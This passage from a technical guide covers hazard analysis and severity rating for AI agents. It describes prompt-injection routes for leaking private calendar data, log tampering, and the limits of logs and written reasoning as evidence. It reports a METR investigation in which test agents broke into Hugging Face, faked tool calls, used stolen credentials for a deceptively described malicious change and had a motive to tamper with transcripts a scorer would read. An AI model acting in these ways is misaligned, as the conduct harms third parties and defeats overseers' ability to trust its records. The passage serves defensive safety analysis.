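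To see why the two tools need a joint rating, suppose the calendar holds 400 events, 30 of them private, and the agent has no stored notes. The next table shows how many private event titles an outsider could receive.

| Tools | What the agent knows | Private titles disclosed | Severity for L-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `list_events` only | All 400 events | 0 | None |
| `send_email` only | The event that the user has just entered | 1 | Serious |
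| Both | All 400 events | 30 | Severe |

A reviewer who rated each tool separately and kept the worse result would expect one disclosure and a Serious rating. Adding the two results (0 + 1) gives the same answer. Only a reviewer who rates the whole route from reading to sending will find the other 29 titles, so the analyst should rate each such route as a whole.

Meta's "Agents Rule of Two" is a shorter check. According to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026), it allows an agent that works without human approval to have at most two of three properties: access to private data, exposure to outsiders' text, and a way to send data out. Attacks such as EchoLeak depend on all three. `list_events` gives the calendar agent the first two, because it returns strangers' invitations along with private event titles. Adding `send_email`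 would give it the third, so the rule would then require human approval.

The rule gives the right warning here, but it can't replace a severity rating. It treats an agent that could leak one title the same as an agent that could leak 30. It also permits an agent that reads private data and sends email but never reads outsiders' text, even though that agent could still tell Bob about the medical appointment.

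### What MIL-STD-882E and CVSS measure

Safety engineers included reversibility in severity ratings long before anyone had to rate AI agents. *MIL-STD-882E* has four severity categories, and a mishap belongs in a category if it meets any one of that category's criteria.

| Category | Harm to people | Harm to the environment | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | Irreversible and significant | $10 million or more |
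| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or at least three people in hospital | Reversible and significant | $1 million to $10 million |
| Marginal | At least one lost working day | Reversible and moderate | $100,000 to $1 million |
| Negligible | No lost working day | Minimal | Less than $100,000 |

In the environmental column, Catastrophic and Critical differ only in whether the damage is reversible. The other columns suit the calendar agent poorly. The standard has no criterion for privacy, so if the agent disclosed a diagnosis and the user lost a $60,000 job as a result, the harm would count as Negligible. The money thresholds are also conventions, which the Department of Defense raised in this edition. A team can borrow the standard's structure but has to write its own criteria for each severity level.

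Because the failure probability of software is hard to estimate, the standard has analysts combine severity with the software's degree of control. The result determines how thoroughly developers must test the software. The highest level of control is for software that can cause a mishap before anyone could detect the problem and intervene. The next level is for software that leaves time for an independent safeguard to act. By this test, an agent that sends emails immediately has more control than one whose emails wait ten minutes for a policy check. According to AcqNotes, a reference site on US defence procurement, the standard's scope now includes hazards from autonomy and artificial intelligence.

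Security teams more often use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores software flaws from 0 to 10. The base score reflects how easily an attacker can exploit the flaw and how much this harms the confidentiality, integrity and availability of systems. Version 4.0 rates harm to the system with the flaw separately from harm to other systems the attack can reach through it. OWASP points out that the second rating is particularly important for agents because of the tools they can call.

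CVSS rates effects on systems, which can differ greatly from losses to people. In one of OWASP's examples, false data leads an agent at a water treatment plant to shut off a city's water supply. OWASP gives this a base score of 6.9, or Medium, partly because it recorded no effect on any other system. CVSS 4.0 has a supplementary Recovery metric that includes the value "irrecoverable", but it does not change the score. It also concerns restoring a service, so it would not capture a permanent disclosure.

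### OWASP's scoring system for agents

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) starts with the CVSS 4.0 base score and adds to it according to the agent's abilities. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates version 0.8 to 19 March, and Spektion, a security company, still gives 0.8 as the version in mid-2026. The formula has two steps:

uplift = (10 − CVSS base) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

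AIVSS = (CVSS base + uplift) × mitigation factor

The factor sum adds ratings of 0, 0.5 or 1 for ten properties: autonomy, tools, reliance on natural language, use of context, unpredictability, opacity, persistent memory, changing identity, interaction with other agents, and self-modification. The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists, and 0.50 if nobody has reported an exploit. The mitigation factor ranges from 1.00 for weak or absent countermeasures to 0.67 for strong ones.

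In OWASP's example of memory poisoning, a disgruntled employee corrupts the database behind a public relations agent, which then leaks internal company data. The CVSS base score is 5.8, the factor sum is 7.5, the threat multiplier is 0.97, and there are no effective countermeasures:

uplift = (10 − 5.8) × 0.75 × 0.97 = 3.06

AIVSS = (5.8 + 3.06) × 1.00 = 8.9

The agent's abilities raise the rating from Medium to High. When the increase is large compared with the base score, OWASP advises teams to restrict the agent instead of relying on patching the flaw. This advice is sound and consistent with the view that severity depends on deployment.

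The formula only partly reflects that view. None of the ten factors measures reversibility, although one of OWASP's tool misuse scenarios involves an agent that deletes the root directory because it misinterprets "clear cache". The factor for tools is also coarse. OWASP gives 0.5 for a narrowly limited mixture of reading and writing, which describes the calendar agent both with and without `send_email`. The assessor would therefore have to use the CVSS part of the formula to distinguish a wrong calendar from a disclosed diagnosis.

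Other factors raise the score without making any loss worse. In the goal manipulation example, an attacker gradually leads an online assistant to give inaccurate answers. OWASP rates the assistant's tools at 0 and the attack's CVSS base score is 2.1, but the final score is 7.1, or High, because of properties such as opacity and unpredictability. Those properties may well make the attack harder to notice, which is a reason to monitor the assistant, but they don't make the answers more harmful.

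The formula also mixes severity with likelihood. Strong countermeasures multiply the whole score by 0.67, so even a 10 drops to 6.7, which is Medium. If a policy check stops nearly every email that contains a private title, disclosures become rare, but each one is just as severe. A hazard analyst needs to keep the original severity on record in case the check fails. The threat multiplier has a similar effect because it depends on evidence of exploitation, much like ATLAS's maturity grades.

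Seven of OWASP's ten examples score as Critical, and OWASP tells users to treat scores within the same band as equivalent. A company that already sorts its software flaws by CVSS may still find AIVSS convenient, because the two systems use the same bands. It should record the severity of the loss next to the AIVSS score.

### Why multiplying ranks misleads

Severity scales are usually ordinal, so their levels have an order but no fixed distances between them. "Never reversible" is worse than "reversible at a cost", but nobody has shown that it is one and a half times as bad. Many teams still number the levels and multiply the numbers.

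When a team multiplies scores for extent and reversibility, the severity ranking can depend on an arbitrary choice of numbers. Suppose the team numbers the levels of each from 1 to 3. An agent that deletes a company's records, which the company can restore at a cost, scores 2 × 2 = 4. An agent that discloses one person's diagnosis scores 1 × 3 = 3, so the deletion ranks as worse. If the team had numbered the reversibility levels 1, 2 and 5, their order would be the same, but the disclosure would score 5 and rank as worse.

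Multiplication also produces misleading ties. With the original numbers, the disclosed diagnosis gets the same score as a false public notice that the operator corrects within minutes (3 × 1 = 3). Multiplying severity by likelihood causes the same problem when a frequent nuisance and a rare disaster get equal scores.

OWASP warns users not to average AIVSS scores, because they are ordinal. The factor sum, which is calculated before the score, has the same problem because it adds ten ordinal ratings. An agent rated 0.5 on all ten factors has a sum of 5. Another agent, rated 1 on four factors and 0 on the rest, has a sum of 4. If OWASP had chosen 0.3 for the middle level, the first agent's sum would be 3, and the second agent would rank higher.

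With a CVSS base score of 5.8 and a threat multiplier of 0.97, both agents stay in the High band whichever number OWASP uses, so a reader who follows its advice to look only at the bands would see no change. Near a boundary, however, a small change in score can change the band. In the memory poisoning example, raising the tools factor from 0.5 to 1 would increase the score only from 8.9 to 9.1, but it would move the finding from High to Critical.

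A lookup table like the one for extent and reversibility avoids the arithmetic. Each cell is a judgement that people can dispute directly, and renumbering the levels doesn't change the ratings. *AIVSS Maturity and Prioritization*, a third-party tool, similarly sorts findings into groups because CVSS scores are ordinal. OWASP is also drafting a version of SSVC (Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization), which uses a series of questions to decide what to fix first.

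Multiplication is fine when the numbers are real quantities, such as an error rate per conflict and the number of conflicts in a year. The result is a frequency, and the team still has to decide how bad each error would be.

### How often real actions are irreversible or reviewed

The largest published measurement is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). It covers 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through Anthropic's public interface in late 2025 and early 2026. Claude, Anthropic's own model, classified the calls:

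- 0.8 per cent appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.
- 73 per cent appeared to have a person involved in some way.
- 80 per cent came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval.

The figure for human involvement is probably too high, because Anthropic found that Claude sometimes identified a person where there was none. Some of the riskiest calls may also have come from tests. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where an agent might edit the same file many times, so agents that finish a task in a few calls have less weight in the figures.

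For these reasons, 0.8 per cent is a poor estimate for any particular agent. When the calendar agent resolves a conflict with one call to `list_events`, one to `update_event` and three emails, three of its five calls are irreversible. Even if each call had only an independent 0.8 per cent chance of being irreversible, a task of 100 calls would have a 55 per cent chance of including at least one irreversible call. Irreversible calls probably cluster in certain agents, so the actual share of 100-call tasks that include one is likely to be lower.

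Anthropic judged each call in isolation because it could not link the calls into sessions. One group of calls, in which agents automatically sent meeting reminders with information they had gathered, closely resembles the calendar agent's work. The group's average risk score was 1.7 on a scale from 1 to 10. That score may be right for most reminders, but judging calls in isolation could easily miss a case where an earlier call had gathered something private.

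A person appeared to be involved in 87 per cent of tool calls on the simplest tasks, but in 67 per cent on highly complex ones. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each action to watching and stepping in when needed. That works for file edits, which the user can reverse, but interrupting the agent can't recall an email it has already sent.

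Figures from other companies are harder to interpret. Cursor, a coding tool company, reports that a model-based classifier has to review only a small share of its agent's actions, because permitted-command lists and isolated environments already cover many of the rest. The company had to look for cases where the classifier gave different verdicts on the same action. Adversa AI's *AIRQ* (2026) assessed 100 popular agents and found that 98 per cent combined private data, untrusted content and outbound actions by default. It also attributes 76 per cent of an agent's "blast radius", or potential damage, to its ability to run tools. Adversa AI sells security for agents and helped design the measure, so the 76 per cent may partly reflect how the formula weights tools.

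An operator can get more relevant figures from its own agent by counting the emails it sent and how many of them a person saw beforehand, and by measuring how long it took someone to notice each mistake.

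## Untraceable actions and the closing of hazards

An operator can count its agent's emails and time its mistakes only if they were recorded. OWASP's T8, Repudiation and Untraceability, covers agents whose actions nobody can trace or account for because of insufficient logs or opaque decisions. These gaps in traceability rarely cause an unsafe action, but they can prevent a team from showing that it has dealt with one.

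*Repudiation* means that someone can deny an action and nobody can prove otherwise. If the calendar agent sends a rude email, a user who requested it can blame the agent, and a user who never requested it may be unable to prove that.

### Four ways a record can fail

T8 combines problems that need different remedies. The simplest is a *missing record*. The calendar agent sends an email, but the program stores nothing because its developer set it to log only errors. In one of OWASP's scenarios, which needs no attacker, repeated logging failures leave an agent in a regulated industry with incomplete audit trails, so nobody can check whether its decisions followed the rules.

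A record can also show the wrong identity. The mail service lists the user as the sender of every email the agent sends, because the agent uses the user's token. OWASP covers this problem mainly under T9, which includes a scenario where an attacker deliberately incriminates another user.

An *altered record* was once correct, or would have been if nobody had interfered. In OWASP's expense-claims example, an attacker uses injected text to make a logging agent remove fraudulent transactions from the log. The closest ATLAS entry is AML.T0092, in which an attacker edits or deletes messages in a user's chat history, or creates new threads, to hide their actions. The attacker needs the user's authentication token or access to the chat interface. MITRE adds that many chat programs load the history only when the user opens a conversation, so an injected prompt may never appear on screen. MITRE grades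 the technique "Demonstrated". The entry concerns chat histories, so an analyst must still consider tampering with the operator's own logs.

Finally, an accurate log can still leave an *unexplained action*. The log correctly records that the agent emailed Bob the title of the medical appointment, but not whether the cause was the user, a planted instruction or the model's mistake.

### What it takes to close a hazard

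A team can reasonably close a hazard when it has a control, evidence that the control is in place in the running system, and evidence that it works there. MIL-STD-882E similarly distinguishes between verifying that developers have implemented a measure and validating that it is effective.

For H-1, in which unauthorized people can read private event details, the control might be a policy check that blocks emails containing such details. The team would show that the check is in place with the deployed configuration and a test email that it blocks. To show that the check works, the team would examine the emails the agent sent over several months.

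The military standard accepts tests and analysis as evidence of effectiveness. An agent also needs evidence from operation, because its model, its instructions and the text it reads can change after release. Carlucci and colleagues similarly recommend that companies combine tests of the model with continuing checks that the controls remain effective. When they reviewed published governance documents, they marked each requirement as evidenced, violated or unknown. The same verdicts suit a hazard log. A hazard marked "unknown" should stay open even if nobody has found a fault, and a closed hazard should return to "unknown" when the agent gets a new model or tool, until the team has checked it again.

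### Does T8 stop a team from closing anything?

The argument that it does has four premises:

1. A team can close a hazard only if it has evidence that the control works in operation.
2. That evidence comes from records of what the agent did.
3. To judge whether the control worked, the team must also know why the agent acted.
4. Where T8 applies, the records of actions or reasons are missing or unreliable.

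If all four are true, no hazard that depends on the agent's behaviour can be closed until the team has dealt with T8.

The first premise does not apply to designs that make a hazard impossible. If the developer removes `send_email`, nobody has to read old emails to know that the agent no longer discloses anything through that tool.

A calculation shows why the second premise is strong. Suppose the agent has sent 1,000 emails and reviewers find no private title in any of them. If those emails are typical of future ones, the team can be 95 per cent confident that the agent discloses a title in fewer than about 0.3 per cent of emails. Now suppose that 50 of the 1,000 left no record. All 50 could have contained a private title, so the team can't rule out a rate of 5 per cent. It also can't assume that the missing emails resemble the others, because the fault that stopped the logging may also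 have caused a disclosure. The mail service's own list of sent messages would fill the gap, since the records don't have to come from the agent.

The third premise is the weak one. A program at the tool boundary can enforce a constraint on each call, and a reviewer can verify the constraint without knowing the agent's reasons. Mellafe Zuvic's ScopeGate, for example, compares account numbers with approved values. For H-1, the reviewer needs the text of each email, its recipients and the list of attendees at the time. An email that contains no private details is safe in this respect, whatever led the agent to send it.

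This reply covers some unsafe control actions much better than others:

| Unsafe control action | Can a check at the tool boundary verify the constraint? | Record that the reviewer needs |
|---|---|---|
| The agent emails a private title to a non-attendee | Yes for fixed notifications, less reliably for free text, which may paraphrase the title | Text, recipients and attendees |
| The agent moves a meeting and leaves an attendee out of the notifications | Yes, if the check also requires certain calls | Attendees and sent messages |
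| The agent moves a meeting that the user has not agreed to move | Only if it receives the user's approval directly | The approval, stored where the agent cannot edit it |
| The agent falsely tells the user that a meeting has moved | No, because the agent makes no tool call | The conversation and the state of the calendar |
| An attacker sends email with the agent's stolen token | No, because the attacker bypasses the check | The mail service's own log |

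The agent's reasons matter when a control is meant to address a particular cause. Suppose an operator responds to three bad emails by installing a filter for planted instructions, and the agent sends no more bad emails for three months. This is evidence that the filter works only if planted instructions caused the original emails. If the model had disclosed the titles out of politeness, the filter did nothing and the lack of further bad emails was luck.

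So T8 doesn't block the closure of every hazard. Missing, misattributed or altered records undermine almost any closure that relies on evidence from operation, even when the hazard is controlled at the tool boundary. Unexplained actions matter mainly when the control is a filter, a change to the instructions or further training of the model.

### One email, three explanations

Suppose an email containing the title of the medical appointment has gone to an outside address under the user's name. The user may have asked for it, the model may have made a mistake, or the agent may have followed an injected instruction. To tell these apart, the operator needs at least the following record:

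| What to record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| The time of each call and a running number | The order of events, and whether any calls are missing |
| The agent's identity, the user it acted for and the credential it used | Whether the agent or the user sent the email |
| The user's exact words, how they entered the session and what any confirmation screen showed | Whether the user requested or approved this email |
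| Everything the model read, including stored notes, with the source of each part | Whether someone else's text asked for the disclosure |
| The versions of the model, instructions, tools and rules | Whether the team can recreate the situation |
| The call, the policy check's decision and the mail service's confirmation | What the agent requested and what the service actually sent |

If the user requested the email, the record will contain the request. The operator also has to know how the request got there, because a prompt from a "Summarize with AI" button can look like the user's own words.

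An injected instruction is harder to establish, because finding one in the context doesn't prove that it caused the email. The team can rerun the task many times with the invitation and many times without it, using a test mailbox. If the agent discloses the title in 40 per cent of runs with the invitation and 10 per cent without it, then about three-quarters of the disclosures in the first set are due to the invitation:

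(40 − 10) ÷ 40 = 75 per cent.

If the rates are nearly equal, the agent would probably have disclosed the title anyway, and removing the invitation would not solve the problem.

The team attributes an action to model error by ruling out the other two explanations, so this finding is less certain when the record is incomplete. For example, if the program didn't store the source of each note in memory, an instruction planted months earlier could look like the user's preference.

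The AI tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* records much less. For every model call, it stores the time, step, model and settings, text lengths, delay and any error. It stores the prompt and response only as hashes, short codes calculated from the text, unless the user chooses to keep the full text. This limits the exposure of sensitive data. An investigator can use a hash to confirm that a surviving copy of an invitation is the one the model read, but can't use it to recover an invitation the attacker has deleted.

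The calendar agent's operator therefore has to keep the full text for a while, so the log will contain the title of the medical appointment. If too many employees can open the log, the remedy for T8 creates H-1. The operator can encrypt the texts, let only investigators read them, and keep only the hashes once the texts are no longer needed.

### Identity, tracing and tamper-evident logs

Several existing technologies can supply parts of this record. The Internet Engineering Task Force's *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (2020) allows an access token to name both the user and the party acting for them. A mail service that supported this could record that the calendar agent sent an email on the user's behalf. Some companies also give agents their own identities, for example through Microsoft's Entra Agent ID. This makes the agent's actions easier to separate from the user's, although the actions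 of anyone who stole the identity would be recorded as the agent's. Neither technology identifies the stranger whose invitation influenced the agent.

Many developers trace their software with OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does. Its conventions for generative AI link each model call to the tool calls that belong to the same task. By default, they leave out the content of prompts and tool inputs, because it may be sensitive. A default trace would therefore show that the agent called `list_events` and then `send_email`, but not what the invitation said.

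To detect later changes, a program can chain the log entries together. It calculates a hash for each new entry from that entry and the hash before it:

hash of entry *n* = H(hash of entry *n* − 1, entry *n*).

If someone alters an entry in a hash-chained log, that entry's hash no longer matches, and neither does any later one. An attacker who controls the whole log could recalculate all the hashes, so the operator has to copy the latest hash regularly to a place the attacker can't reach.

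OWASP recommends that logs be cryptographically signed and immutable. A signature shows which key signed an entry, and a hash chain shows that nobody has changed it since. Neither shows that the entry was true when written or that the program logged every action. The program that records the calls should therefore run outside the agent, and the team should compare its log with the mail service's.

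### Evidence from the Hugging Face investigation

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined the intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's test agents. The investigators had an unusually rich record, with more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. By matching messages with the agents that wrote and read them, they could reconstruct how the agents divided up the work and why they attacked.

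The record still had gaps. The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so METR estimated these and checked its method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. It also traced 100 randomly chosen messages back to the transcripts and estimated from them that it had a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board. Some of the missing activity was lost when the agents' machines reset to an earlier state.

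In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, agents had faked tool calls, so that the transcript showed one command while the machine ran another. The fakes METR found were small tests and easy to spot, but its automated search missed several cases. A hash chain would not have helped, because these records were false from the start and it would have preserved them unchanged.

METR found no case in which an agent successfully deleted messages or rewrote a transcript afterwards, but it couldn't rule this out. By 19 July, agents had administrator rights on a cluster that ran the message board, and OpenAI didn't copy the board's contents until 20 July. Successful tampering might also leave no trace. METR argues that serious attempts would probably have left some partial successes that went further than the small tests but fell short of a perfect deletion. This inference is reasonable, but a copy of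 the log stored beyond the agents' reach would be stronger evidence.

The agents had a motive to tamper because they expected the benchmark's scorer to read their transcripts. An analyst should therefore treat a log as a possible target if the agent may have learned that someone uses the log to judge its work.

Limited access and the length of the transcripts caused further problems. OpenAI first provided about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR substantially revised its report after receiving a broader set. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to delegate much of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. These agents made mistakes and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious code change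 under a harmless description, and the summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. METR noticed no deliberate lies in the analysis but wasn't confident that it would have detected them.

METR also couldn't run the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident. The investigators therefore couldn't repeat a run with one message removed, as in the test of the calendar invitation. They could see that agents gave one another assignments, but couldn't tell whether earlier training to collaborate had led the agents to treat these as instructions.

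The investigation explains much of what happened, but it can't close the hazard because its agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside investigators to examine the training that may have reinforced such behaviour and whether the planned countermeasures address the cause. Those questions are much closer to the conditions for closure.

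### How far to trust a model's written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and in the Hugging Face case this text was the best evidence of motive. The agents' mistaken belief about the scorer appears repeatedly in their written reasoning and fits their messages and actions.

Written reasoning can also leave out what influenced the model. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to test questions and examined the cases in which a model used the hint to choose its answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. Both models are now old and newer ones may differ, but the experiment shows why reasoning that doesn't mention an influence is poor evidence that there was none. The calendar agent could follow a planted instruction while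 writing only that Bob would want to know the reason for the change.

If the agent writes that the invitation contained an instruction to explain every change, the team has a much better lead, which it can test by rerunning the task without the invitation. The reasoning would be less informative if the agent expected to be judged on it. Outsiders also may not see the original wording. OpenAI allowed METR to publish only 30 verbatim excerpts, so METR had to paraphrase the others.

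### Missing feedback or a loss in its own right

In most analyses, the analyst should record T8 once, as missing feedback, and link it to every control that uses the same log. For the calendar agent, these controls could include the daily summary of changes, the search for a poisoned note and the operator's review of blocked calls. A log failure would weaken all of them at once, but a table with one row per control would make it look like several separate problems.

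The feedback also has to arrive in time for its purpose. Carlucci and colleagues question whether a 30-minute monitoring delay is short enough for fast-acting agents. A log that arrives half an hour late can't stop Bob from reading an email, but it is still useful evidence for closing H-1.

T8 becomes a loss when a stakeholder needs the record itself, for example because a regulator requires it. The analyst can then add a loss (the operator cannot show what the agent did), a hazard (the agent can act without leaving the required record) and an unsafe control action (the program carries out a call while the log is unavailable). The obvious control is to refuse any call that the program can't log first. For the calendar agent, however, a broken log would then stop notifications too, which could lead to H-2, a calendar that no longer matches what the attendees know.

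The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, requires systems it classifies as high-risk to log events automatically throughout their lifetime (*EU AI Act Article 12 delay*, 2026). The logs must cover risks, modifications, monitoring after the system reaches the market, and monitoring of its operation. Companies must keep them for at least six months.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on 24 July, amended the Act. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates:

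- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment, education and biometrics
- 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems built into products that EU safety law already covers.

An ordinary calendar agent is probably not high-risk, but an agent that decides which job applicants to interview probably is. The operator of such a hiring agent should add the loss now so that the developer can design the log before December 2027. Other laws or contracts may require records sooner.

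An operator could meet the Act's duties and still lack the evidence to close a hazard. The logging categories are broad, and a log could cover them without preserving the text of the invitation that misled the agent. Keeping logs for six months may also not be enough for an agent with long-term memory. If a stranger plants a note in January and the agent acts on it in September, the operator needs the January record to find out who wrote it. The program should therefore keep a record of each note's source for as long as the agent can use the note, and afterwards for as long as someone might need to investigate an action based on it.
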